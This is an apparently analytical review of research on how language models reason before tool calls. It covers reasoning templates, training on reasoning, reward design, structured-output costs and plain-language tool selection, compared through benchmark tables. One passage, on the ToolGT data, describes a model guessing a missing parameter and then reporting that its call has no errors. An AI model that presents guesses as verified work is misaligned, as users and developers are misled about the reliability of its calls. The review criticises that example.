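A reasoning template is a fixed list of steps that a model must write out before it calls a tool. Qi's template is about as short as one can be, with one line for the function and one for its arguments. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-step template and compares it with free-form reasoning and no reasoning.

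### The seven steps

This is how a model might fill in the template for the first call in the flight example:

| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Identify functions | The user needs to know whether flight XY123 is late. `check_flight_status` returns the scheduled and estimated landing times. |
| Decide whether they are relevant | It is relevant now. The two pickup tools depend on the delay, so neither fits yet. |
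| Read the documentation | It requires `flight_number` (string) and `date` (string, YYYY-MM-DD). |
| Extract and validate parameters | The request gives XY123 and 12 December 2026. Nothing is missing. |
| Convert types or implicit values | 12 December 2026 becomes 2026-12-12. |
| Draft the call | `check_flight_status(flight_number="XY123", date="2026-12-12")` |
| Recheck the call | The tool exists, both arguments are present, and the date has the right format and matches the request. |

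Some of these steps target errors that a comparison with the schemas would miss. Deciding on relevance could stop the agent from confirming the pickup too early, and writing out the conversion makes a wrong date easier to spot. The final recheck is a weaker safeguard because the model is checking its own draft, and ordinary software can check the format more reliably. The template also has no step for reading a result or choosing a branch. After the landing times came back, the agent would have to restart the template and calculate the delay during one of the existing steps.

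The steps above follow the paper's description of the template. The prompt in the paper's appendix divides the work differently and has no separate decision on relevance, because its second step is to pick the functions the model has identified.

All of this reasoning comes before the call and does not change the call's format. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) instead adds a reasoning field to the call itself, and *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaces the structured call with plain language.

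### Accuracy with the template in the prompt

Dang and colleagues used two benchmarks. BFCL-v2 is the second version of the Berkeley leaderboard, without the tasks that execute calls. Nexus has eight categories of function-calling tasks, including nested calls, in which one call supplies an argument for another. The table gives scores with no reasoning, with an instruction to think step by step, and with the template, in that order.

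| Model | BFCL-v2 | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.52 → 78.70 → 80.83 | 45.42 → 44.87 → 51.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.25 → 80.59 → 80.24 | 34.01 → 35.26 → 36.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.50 → 75.05 → 76.81 | 35.76 → 38.46 → 41.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.75 → 66.70 → 69.65 | 30.06 → 30.06 → 33.09 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.90 → 65.19 → 66.32 | 22.08 → 27.78 → 28.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.33 → 62.25 → 73.28 | 38.57 → 35.38 → 40.78 |
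| Mistral-7B | 57.55 → 48.94 → 46.88 | 9.05 → 22.26 → 20.80 |

The template beat free-form reasoning for five of the seven models on BFCL-v2 and six on Nexus. Its average lead was 2.4 points on BFCL-v2 and 2.7 on Nexus, but the BFCL-v2 figure drops to 0.9 without Qwen-2.5-14B, for which free-form reasoning did unusually badly. The clearest gain was GPT-4o's on Nexus, where the template added about six points and free-form reasoning made no real difference.

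Two models did much worse on BFCL-v2 when they reasoned. Dang and colleagues suggest that Qwen-2.5-14B had been trained so heavily on direct function calls that reasoning disrupted what it had learned. But its score fell only on synthetic requests, from 89.0 to 61.6 with free-form reasoning and to 79.2 with the template. On requests from real users, its score rose slightly. If reasoning disrupted its calls in general, both scores should have fallen, so a formatting problem in some types of task seems at least as likely.

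The researchers looked at Mistral-7B's outputs and found that the model had trouble following the template and getting the format right. They attributed this to limited training in following instructions. Either kind of reasoning still more than doubled the model's very low score on Nexus.

### Gains without written steps

Dang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in function-calling mode, in which it outputs the call directly. When they put the template in its prompt, the model wrote none of the steps, but its BFCL-v2 score still rose from 74.79 to 80.26. When the prompt told it to think step by step instead of giving the template, the score rose to 78.83, though the model could not visibly follow that instruction either.

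The model therefore gained more than five points from instructions, without writing any reasoning. When GPT-4o wrote out the steps, it scored 80.83, only half a point more, although the two modes also differ in how the model produces its calls. A fair test of written reasoning would give every model the template as advice and let only half of them write the steps. Dang and colleagues did not run this test, and they report no Nexus scores for function-calling mode. GPT-4o's large gain on that benchmark could therefore come from the instructions or from writing out the steps.

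Their BFCL-v2 breakdown, which shows what improved, covers five of the models above and two in function-calling mode. Results are again in the order no reasoning, free-form reasoning and template.

| Model | Synthetic requests | Real users' requests | Whether any tool applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, function-calling mode | 84.9 → 86.0 → 87.7 | 69.8 → 63.5 → 66.5 | 67.3 → 85.0 → 84.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, function-calling mode | 85.2 → 84.5 → 86.8 | 69.4 → 64.6 → 67.6 | 66.7 → 85.0 → 82.3 |
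| GPT-4o-mini | 88.8 → 85.9 → 86.4 | 73.7 → 72.6 → 72.0 | 75.3 → 82.3 → 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 → 81.9 → 85.0 | 66.4 → 62.3 → 65.1 | 40.4 → 52.3 → 55.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 86.2 → 84.1 → 83.9 | 73.0 → 66.6 → 68.1 | 12.5 → 38.8 → 41.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89.0 → 61.6 → 79.2 | 70.0 → 70.3 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 72.0 → 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2 → 56.6 → 57.6 | 54.6 → 54.8 → 51.0 | 64.3 → 41.4 → 37.6 |

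With the template, six of the seven models got better at judging whether any tool applied, and six of the seven got worse at calling tools for real users. So on this benchmark the template mainly helped models recognize when not to call a tool, and a plain instruction to think helped nearly as much. The template's advantage over free-form reasoning was that it harmed the calls themselves less. Yin and colleagues found the opposite effect on declining to call tools, which their model almost stopped doing after training to reason before each call. Reasoning can apparently make a model decline more or less often, depending on how developers elicit it.

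These models all date from 2024, and none of them reasons by default. Small models have since improved without a template. *CopT* (2026) reports a score of 77.5 for Qwen3.5-2B with free-form reasoning on single-turn tasks from the leaderboard's fourth version, though scores on different versions are not directly comparable. Built-in thinking helped most models in the tests by Ye and colleagues, but not Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. In one task, Opus without thinking found the location of a clash by trying the two countries named in the request, one after the other. With thinking, it tried to infer other locations and failed. Adding a seven-step template to such reasoning might well make this worse.

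### Training the steps into a model

A model can also learn the steps in training, so that it no longer needs them in its prompt. Dang and colleagues built a training set called ToolGT for this purpose, using GPT-4o-mini in three stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini receives the request, the tools, the template and the correct call. It writes reasoning that follows the template while pretending not to know the answer.
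2. GPT-4o-mini receives the request, the tools and this reasoning, but not the template or the correct call, and produces a call.
3. Software compares the new call with the correct one, first exactly and then by structure, so that a different order of arguments does not matter. If they still differ, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the new call would do just as well.

The researchers started with 11,488 single-turn examples from ToolACE, a synthetic set of tool-calling dialogues, and kept 10,830 after filtering. The filter ensures that the reasoning leads to an acceptable call, but not that the reasoning is sound, because GPT-4o-mini had access to the answer when it wrote the reasoning and could justify any value.

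In the paper's own sample, a user asks for the top market trends in the US without giving the type of trend, which the tool requires. The reasoning states that the type is missing, fills in "MARKET_INDEXES" as a common choice, and then reports in the recheck that the call has no errors, even though the instructions in the same example tell the model to point out missing parameters. A model trained on examples like this learns to present a guess as a step in the procedure.

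Dang and colleagues trained four models on calls alone, on calls with free-form reasoning, and on ToolGT. The scores are in that order:

| Model | BFCL-v2 | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.16 → 74.74 → 75.28 | 29.82 → 30.19 → 30.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.51 → 69.16 → 71.40 | 21.78 → 20.55 → 23.17 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 76.44 → 77.72 → 78.63 | 26.46 → 31.00 → 32.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 78.61 → 79.46 → 79.83 | 35.72 → 35.85 → 37.05 |

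Training on the template beat training on free-form reasoning by an average of 1.0 point on BFCL-v2 and 1.3 on Nexus. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but all eight comparisons favored the template. Mistral-7B scored 46.88 with the template in its prompt and 71.40 after training on it, but training on calls alone had already brought the model to 66.51.

On Nexus, however, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B did worse after training on the template than they did untrained with the template in their prompts (30.23 against 33.09, and 37.05 against 40.78). The researchers blame the lack of nested calls in ToolACE. All four template-trained models scored zero in the nested category of Nexus. The nested tasks don't fully explain Qwen's drop, because even without them it scored 54.22 after training and 56.17 with only the prompt.

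A shorter template may be better for some purposes. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on a simple template that tells the model to pick a tool, work out the arguments, and make no call if no tool fits or information is missing. The seven-step template had higher overall scores (74.10 against 71.27 for Llama), but the simple one was better at judging whether any tool applied, by about four to five points on both models. This is probably because only the simple template mentions the option of not calling a tool.

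### How much the reasoning adds to the training

Any claim that reasoning improves a trained model needs a comparison with the same training without reasoning, because training on tool calls alone can improve a model substantially. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on tool calls without written reasoning. All six improved on held-out tasks from the same datasets, and the smallest model's score rose from 66.0% to 85.6% on one dataset.

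*From Language to Action in Arabic* (Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues, 2026) lacks this comparison. The researchers first trained FunctionGemma, a Google model with only 270 million parameters, on Arabic requests paired with calls. This cut the share of unreadable calls from 87% to below 1%. They then trained this model further on 12,000 examples with reasoning before the call. On 240 test samples, this version chose the right function 99.2% of the time and got the arguments right.

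Those near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the reasoning helped. Nacar and colleagues do not report how the earlier model did on the same 240 samples, and they did not give it an equal amount of extra training without reasoning. The version that reasoned was also trained on additional examples in which no tool was needed. The earlier model chose the right function for 62% to 76% of requests, depending on the dialect, but it was tested on a different and much larger set of samples.

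Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, compared training with and without written reasoning, using 5,518 ToolACE examples and Qwen2.5 as the base model. Training on calls alone scored 81.47 on the Berkeley leaderboard, and adding reasoning from a stronger model raised this to 82.71. Reinforcement learning, with no reasoning to copy, scored 83.24. The reward was 1 if the model wrote some reasoning in the required place and its call exactly matched the correct one, and 0 otherwise. In a separate experiment on more data, a 7B model scored 84.82 with the reasoning requirement and 81.94 without it. Written reasoning with no prescribed steps therefore raised scores by roughly one to three points in these experiments.

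Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRIOR* that the content of the reasoning matters too. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to zoom in on pictures and run code, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they deleted about half of the reasoning before each call, mostly from the middle, and left the calls, results and answers unchanged. They also doubled the passes through the data, so the model saw a similar amount of reasoning in total. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. They suggest that the deleted sentences connected what the model already knew with what it needed the tool to find out.

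Choosing training examples with more reasoning per call also raised accuracy, from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4%, so most of the gain came from the mix. The selection also changed the effect of tool access, which lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for the original model but raised it by 1.2 points for the model trained on the selected examples.

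Hu and colleagues also explain why a model may give up its tools during reinforcement learning. Let I be the share of runs that use a tool, and let C and D be the success rates of runs with and without one. In their idealised model, I changes at the rate

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D),

so tool use grows only if it pays. After imitating examples with many calls and little reasoning before each, the model used tools in 51% of runs. Reinforcement learning cut this to 5%.

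### Rewarding reasoning that supports the arguments

A reward for correct calls does not require the reasoning to have anything to do with the call. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, try to fix this by rewarding the reasoning as well. Their model first names a function and then analyses each parameter in turn. Its total reward is

R = 3 × R_binary + R_CER + R_SMV.

The binary term, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, is 1 if the format is right and the call exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

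The second term, called the chain-of-thought effectiveness reward, measures whether the reasoning helps another model. A small "student" model, based on Llama3.2-3B, reads the reasoning and tries five times to produce the call. The reward is the student's success rate with the reasoning minus its usual success rate without it, so misleading reasoning gets a negative reward. If the student usually succeeds 40% of the time and the reasoning raises this to 80%, the reward is 0.4.

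The third term covers the specification, modification and value of each argument. For the date in the flight example, the specification is the format YYYY-MM-DD, the modification is the change from "12 December 2026" to that format, and the value is the date in the call. Software compares the reasoning about each argument with notes that a language model wrote in advance, and gives credit for similar meaning. It does this only when the call is correct.

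Cheng and colleagues trained four small models on 2,500 ToolACE examples. They compared R2IF with the binary reward alone and with ToolRL, an earlier method that scores the format, tool and arguments separately.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Binary reward | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL | 48.83 | 56.72 | 54.04 | 54.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BFCL | 52.68 | 56.74 | 51.44 | 57.71 |
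| Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL | 66.47 | 70.65 | 71.57 | 72.14 |
| Llama3.2-3B | BFCL | 37.59 | 64.26 | 66.26 | 72.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ACEBench | 29.07 | 45.27 | 55.43 | 57.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ACEBench | 55.67 | 43.17 | 61.83 | 62.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ACEBench | 61.77 | 73.90 | 76.27 | 77.17 |
| Llama3.2-3B | ACEBench | 25.43 | 69.83 | 64.23 | 72.90 |

R2IF came first in seven of the eight comparisons, losing to the plain binary reward on the smallest model. The 34.62% gain reported in the abstract is the difference in points between R2IF and the untrained Llama model. R2IF beats the next-best method on the same test by about six points, and its lead on the other models is at most 2.3 points.

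Even these leads may not come from the new rewards. Before reinforcement learning, R2IF models were trained to imitate examples of reasoning from GPT-4o, while the paper describes the two rival methods as using reinforcement learning only. Without this warm start, R2IF's BFCL score fell to 68.91 for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.00 for Llama3.2-3B, both below ToolRL's. Removing either reasoning reward made less difference, lowering Llama's score by three to four points and Qwen2.5-7B's by no more than 0.3. The paper doesn't test a warm start followed by the binary reward alone.

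Cheng and colleagues also measured how the finished models' reasoning affected the student model's success rate. On BFCL, R2IF's reasoning raised it by 0.05 for Llama3.2-3B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-3B, while the reasoning from every rival method lowered it. On ACEBench, R2IF's reasoning lowered it by about 0.3 for all three models tested, a smaller drop than its rivals caused. R2IF's advantage is not surprising, because it trained on this measure.

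People found R2IF's reasoning easier to follow. Eight evaluators judged five tasks each and rated R2IF 4.8 for faithfulness, against 2.7 for ToolRL. But readers can judge only whether the reasoning fits the call, not whether it caused the call. Nearly all of these tests involved a single turn. On a small set of 50 multi-turn tasks, R2IF completed 16% with Qwen2.5-7B, the same as ToolRL.

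## Separating the choice of tool and arguments from the call

A model that fills in a template still has to understand the request, pick a tool, find a value for every parameter and write the result in a format that software can read, all in one output. People who argue for separation think these jobs interfere with each other. They would have the agent choose the tool and its arguments first and write the formal call afterwards, either later in the same output or with a second model.

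The format could do harm in two ways. It can leave no room for reasoning, since a model that has to start its output with a bracket and a tool's name can't work out a delay first. It can also distract the model, which produces brackets, quotation marks and field names by the same token-by-token process as its reasoning. Lack of room is easy to fix by letting the model write before the call. Distraction would be a better reason to use a second model or give up JSON.

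Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments may also be different skills. *AgentFlux* (2025) split each step of an agent's work into two model calls, one for the tool's name and one for its arguments. The agent scored 16% when a local model made both calls, 60.8% when GPT-5-mini made only the first, and 28.8% when GPT-5-mini made only the second. The local model was therefore mainly bad at choosing tools. By contrast, most of gpt-4o's failures on τ-bench came after it had chosen the right kind of call, so which skill needs improvement depends on the model.

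### What a required format costs

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate about formats by comparing answers in ordinary language with answers in JSON and two similar formats. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in ordinary language, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. Under the same three conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 75%, 65% and 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. On classification tasks, a strict format sometimes helped, perhaps because it limited the model to valid answers.

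Some of these losses have mundane causes. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 87% to 23% with prescribed fields, but Tam and colleagues report that 60% of its JSON answers on that test had parsing errors. They conclude that parsing errors were not the main problem. That is right for GPT-3.5 Turbo but probably wrong for Haiku. As a remedy, they had the model answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer to the required format. For most models, this scored about the same as an unrestricted answer.

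Kurt's *Say What You Mean* is a reply from .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structure than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the last-letter task and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so a four-point lead is about six questions and could easily be chance. Kurt's JSON format for that task also had a reasoning field before the answer. His results are therefore good evidence that structure does no harm, but only for formats that leave room for reasoning. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, a blogger who had read both sides ran new tests and found that structure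 lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks, with a less clear result for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Answers in a required format were usually shorter, and models lost the largest number of correct answers where the length changed most. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning on thinking improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

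Lee and colleagues found no average loss in three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, when they merely asked for a format. They also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a correct output depends partly on its format.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a conflicting result for Haiku 4.5, which fell from 88.7% in ordinary prose to 52.5% with a long JSON schema on 100 hard competition problems. The two results can be reconciled, because nearly half of Haiku's JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from running out of tokens rather than from worse reasoning. GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence of distraction. It fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without running out of tokens, and still scored 53.7% when it had to cover the same points in prose.

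Fan also varied the length of the schema:

| Required output | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 56.3% | 59.0% | 86.0% | 92.3% |
| JSON, answer only | 17.0% | 53.7% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 58.7% | 58.3% | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| JSON, separate steps | 54.3% | 47.1% | 86.0% | 93.7% |
| JSON, long nested schema | 42.3% | 36.3% | 55.3% | 93.0% |

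GPT-4o showed the clearest effect: it lost most of its ability to solve the problems without a reasoning field, and adding one restored it. Longer schemas hurt the three weaker models. Sonnet seemed unaffected by them, but two later reruns with the longest schema gave only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in the service, which is plausible because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but the reruns make it less certain that longer schemas don't hurt Sonnet.

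The result closest to an agent's situation comes from forcing a model to call a tool. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in prose but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a forced call, because it wrote the arguments without reasoning first. Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its call, scored 88%, about the same as its score in prose.

The evidence that models lack room to reason is therefore strong. There is also evidence that the format distracts them, but mainly for weaker models with long schemas. Claude Opus 4.7 scored five points lower on competition problems when it had to use JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that was not statistically significant. With extended thinking, the gap shrank to about two points. A current model that thinks before each call already has the room it needs, so separation is likely to help it less than it helps a small model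 that does not reason.

### Reasoning fields inside the call

*Think-Augmented Function Calling*, from researchers at Alibaba and Peking University, keeps the structured call and makes room for reasoning within it. The developer adds a field named `think` to each tool's schema, and complicated parameters get a `think` field of their own. The second call in the flight example might look like this:

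```json
{
  "name": "reschedule_pickup",
  "arguments": {
    "think": "The delay is 2 h 25 min, which is over the limit, so the pickup has to move.",
    "pickup_id": "P-482",
    "new_time": {
      "think": "Estimated landing at 20:25 plus 30 minutes is 20:55.",
      "value": "20:55"
    }
  }
}
```

Before the call runs, a filter removes the reasoning and passes only the values P-482 and 20:55 to the tool. The tool works as it did before, and the developer keeps a record of why the model chose each value.

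As with any agent that reasons first, the probability of the whole output is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the arguments given that reasoning. The `think` field has to come before the value, because reasoning written afterwards cannot change it. GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to put the answer first, so a developer cannot assume the order will be right. The paper registers the main `think` field as optional and does not explain how it enforces the order.

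With a field for each complicated parameter, the model alternates between reasoning and values. If x is the user's input, C is the context (including the tool descriptions), r_i is the reasoning for parameter i and v_i is its value, the paper gives the probability of the whole call as

∏ p(r_i | x, C, r_1, …, r_(i−1)) × p(v_i | x, C, r_1, …, r_i, v_1, …, v_(i−1)).

Each value can therefore depend on its own reasoning and on everything before it. This matters in a database query, for example, where the choice of table limits which filters make sense.

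Reasoning about every parameter would be wasteful, so a complexity score decides which ones get a field:

ψ(p_i) = σ(α₁ × dep(p_i) + α₂ × type(p_i) + α₃ × constraint(p_i)).

Here dep measures how much the parameter depends on others, type measures how complex its data type is, and constraint measures how strict its validation rules are, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The α's are weights, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The paper gives no values for the weights. A parameter gets its own reasoning if its score is above 0.6. If σ is the usual logistic function, the weighted sum must exceed about 0.41.

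All three ingredients describe the tool rather than the request. The parameter `new_time` is a short string that depends on nothing else in its call, so it could easily score below 0.6 and get no reasoning field. But the model has to calculate its value from an earlier result, and it is the argument most likely to be wrong. A score that accounted for where the value has to come from would probably work better for agents.

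The paper tested seven models on ToolBench, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The average pass rate, the share of tasks completed within ten tool calls, rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points for each model. GPT-4o went from 57.5% to 59.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B, which gained the most, went from 28.7% to 31.2%. The gains are small but consistent across models and types of task, and larger than the variation between runs. Both versions ran in a ReAct loop, so the ordinary agent could already reason before each call, and the gains are what the extra fields added to that.

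Some of it may come from tuning, however. The researchers refined the descriptions of the `think` fields over five rounds of feedback, and their method also includes refining the tool descriptions. They mention no similar tuning for the ordinary agent.

The pass rates are better evidence than the assessment of the arguments, although the assessment looks much more impressive. GPT-4o compared the arguments from both versions in 1,000 cases per model. It preferred those written with reasoning 69.6% of the time and the ordinary ones 18.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. But a large improvement in the arguments should have led to more than two extra completed tasks in a hundred. GPT-4o probably favored many arguments for differences that didn't affect whether the call worked, such as a more detailed search phrase. In some cases it was also judging its own output.

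### A plain-language call and a second model

*Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A large planner model decides what to do and describes the call in ordinary language. A small model, trained on the tools, turns that description into a formal call. In the paper's example, the planner asks to use the `paws_shelter` tool to book an interview on November 2, 2025, and the small model writes the JSON with the right operation name and the date as 2025-11-02. The tool's response then goes back to the planner. For the flight, the planner would write something like "Use reschedule_pickup to move pickup P-482 to 20:55".

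The researchers hoped to eliminate misspelled, missing and invented fields. They theorize that memorizing tool formats makes a model worse at learning from its prompt, and that one model should therefore not do both. The evidence for this is mixed. After training on tool calls, a 7B model did worse on GSM8K but showed no similar decline on a broader set of reasoning tasks, and a 1.5B model's scores did not change on either.

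To train the small models, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro invent users, situations and conversations for 30 airline and retail tools and write each call in both forms, which produced 11,241 examples. They then ran τ-bench, always with GPT-4o as the planner. In the baseline, GPT-4o also wrote the JSON, and its prompt encouraged it to do so.

| Model that writes the call | Retail, k=1 | Retail, k=4 | Airline, k=1 | Airline, k=4 |
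|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

All five small models beat the baseline on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, two did slightly better on single attempts and three did worse. Using a larger second model has no clear benefit.

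The main problem with the evaluation is that Roth and colleagues did not compare their agent with GPT-4o's own function calling. They argued that OpenAI had optimized it in ways unrelated to separation. Leaving it out is a fair way to isolate the idea, but a developer choosing a design needs that comparison. In the original τ-bench results, gpt-4o with function calling completed about 61% of the retail tasks, while the best of these two-model agents completed 45%. The small models had also trained on thousands of examples made from these same tools, and GPT-4o had not, so the retail gains may come more from training than from dividing the work between two models.

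In this design, the second model only formats the call, because the planner's sentence already contains the tool and the values. If the planner writes 20:45 instead of 20:55, the second model will produce a valid call with the wrong time. Dividing the work this way can reduce wrong values only if the planner reasons better when it writes in plain language.

*Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design in which one model chooses the tool and its arguments in ordinary language, another writes the code that calls it, and a third, the reviewer, sends mistakes back for correction. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three roles, the system completed 79% of a set of tasks about films, compared with 40% for ReAct and 71% for the best rival method. On ToolBench, it completed 72%, compared with 69% for the same rival. The reviewer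 could ask for several revisions of each step, but the rival could also attempt each task up to three times, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the lead.

*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reverses the roles. A small model with roughly 0.5 to 15 billion parameters decides whether the request needs a tool and handles the call. The large model gets only the result and writes the reply, which keeps the tool schemas out of its context. But the small model also has to choose the tool, which the local models in *AgentFlux* did worst, so the design would need a small model trained well in tool selection.

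### A yes or no for every tool

*Natural Language Tools*, by Johnson, Pain and West, removes JSON altogether. A model called the selector reads the request and a plain description of each tool. It writes down its thinking and then lists every tool with a yes or a no:

```
Thinking: The user needs the flight's status before anything happens to the pickup.
check_flight_status - YES
reschedule_pickup - NO
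confirm_pickup - NO
Assessment finished.
```

A simple parser searches this text for each tool's name and runs the tools marked YES. Another model or program then uses the results. Since the selector has to write a verdict on every tool, it can't overlook one at the end of a long list.

The researchers compared this with ordinary structured calls on ten models, in a customer-service scenario and a mental-health scenario. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%, with gains of 26 points for open models and 11 for closed ones. The new format also used 31% fewer tokens in total, because removing the JSON around the tool descriptions saved more tokens than the longer answers added.

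In July 2026, an independent group published a replication, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026). They rebuilt the test from the published descriptions and ran it on 14 models. Average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 62.3%, and 11 of the 14 models did better with the yes/no format. But results for individual models often differed greatly between the two studies. Each cell gives accuracy with structured calls and then with the yes/no format.

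| Model | *Natural Language Tools* | Somma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% → 92% | 80.3% → 81.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72% → 82% | 59.4% → 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 94% | 18.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% → 95% | 82.1% → 48.3% (partial data) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% → 87% | 79.5% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% → 95% | 69.7% → 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 90% | 67.8% → 67.2% |
| Average of all models in the study | 69.1% → 87.5% | 47.4% → 62.3% |

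Kimi K2 had the largest gain in the original study and none in the replication. GPT-5 was close to parity. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a clear gain to a loss of 34 points, although its structured scores were almost identical in the two studies. Something went wrong on the yes/no side, but the cause is hard to identify because the replication had only six of the eight planned conditions for this model.

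Claude Sonnet 4's structured score of 18.8% is even stranger, because the replication recorded no errors for it. Somma and colleagues suggest that their connection to the model may have been at fault. Six of the 32 requests in the two scenarios need no tool, so an agent that never called any tool would score 18.75%. Claude's calls probably never reached the scoring program, or the model never made any. In either case, the 43-point gain does not measure how well Claude chooses tools in JSON.

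The replication's error handling also inflates the average gain. Structured calls produced 755 errors and the yes/no format 51, which the paper presents as a 93% reduction. But 627 of the 755 came from two models, Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, and a Qwen3 vision model. When at least 70 of the 80 trials in a condition failed, the researchers set its accuracy to zero. This is partly sensible, since Qwen would otherwise have scored 60.7% on the few trials that survived, but it also counts failed connections and unsupported features as wrong choices. Without this rule, the average for structured calls is 51.9% and the gain shrinks from 14.9 points to about 10. The paper also states that the researchers retried API errors until they got a clean response, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of recorded errors.

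The 12 models other than Mistral and Qwen gain about 8.5 points on average. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well raises the average to about nine. The yes/no format therefore probably helps many 2025 models on this test, but by less than either headline figure.

The yes/no format moved the choice of tool into a separate stage, replaced JSON with plain text, asked the model to think first and made it consider every tool by name. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. Neither study tested the effect of thinking by asking for it before an ordinary structured call, or the effect of plain text by using a JSON object with a true or false value for each tool instead. Given the results on formats, the thinking is a strong candidate. So is considering every tool by name, since structured calls in the original study failed more often when a request needed several tools at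 once.

Both studies also used tools without parameters, and each trial was a single request with no conversation, so they provide no evidence about how well a model extracts arguments. In the flight example, "check_flight_status - YES" omits the flight and date, which a separate step would have to supply. The thousands of trials in each study also repeat the same 32 requests, so they provide stronger evidence about those requests than about tool selection in general.

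### A parameter plan for the pickup

None of these designs makes the agent state where each value came from. A parameter plan does. It is a written list of the arguments for a coming call, with each value and its source. The agent would write this one after the flight's status has come back and before it calls `reschedule_pickup`:

| Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `pickup_id` | P-482 | The user's message |
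| `new_time` | 20:55 | Estimated landing of 20:25 from `check_flight_status`, plus the 30 minutes in the user's message |

The model or a short program then copies the two values into the call. The plan can be plain text, which avoids the long nested schemas that hurt weaker models in Fan's tests. It also includes reasoning about `new_time`, which a complexity score might have left out.

The source column is most useful when an argument has no source. If the user had not given a pickup number, an agent that made one up would have to leave the source blank or invent that too. The agent's instructions can tell it to ask the user whenever a source is missing. A model may still enter a vague source. In the ToolGT example, where a model chose "MARKET_INDEXES" as a common value, it would have had to enter something like "common choice", which would at least make the guess easy to spot.

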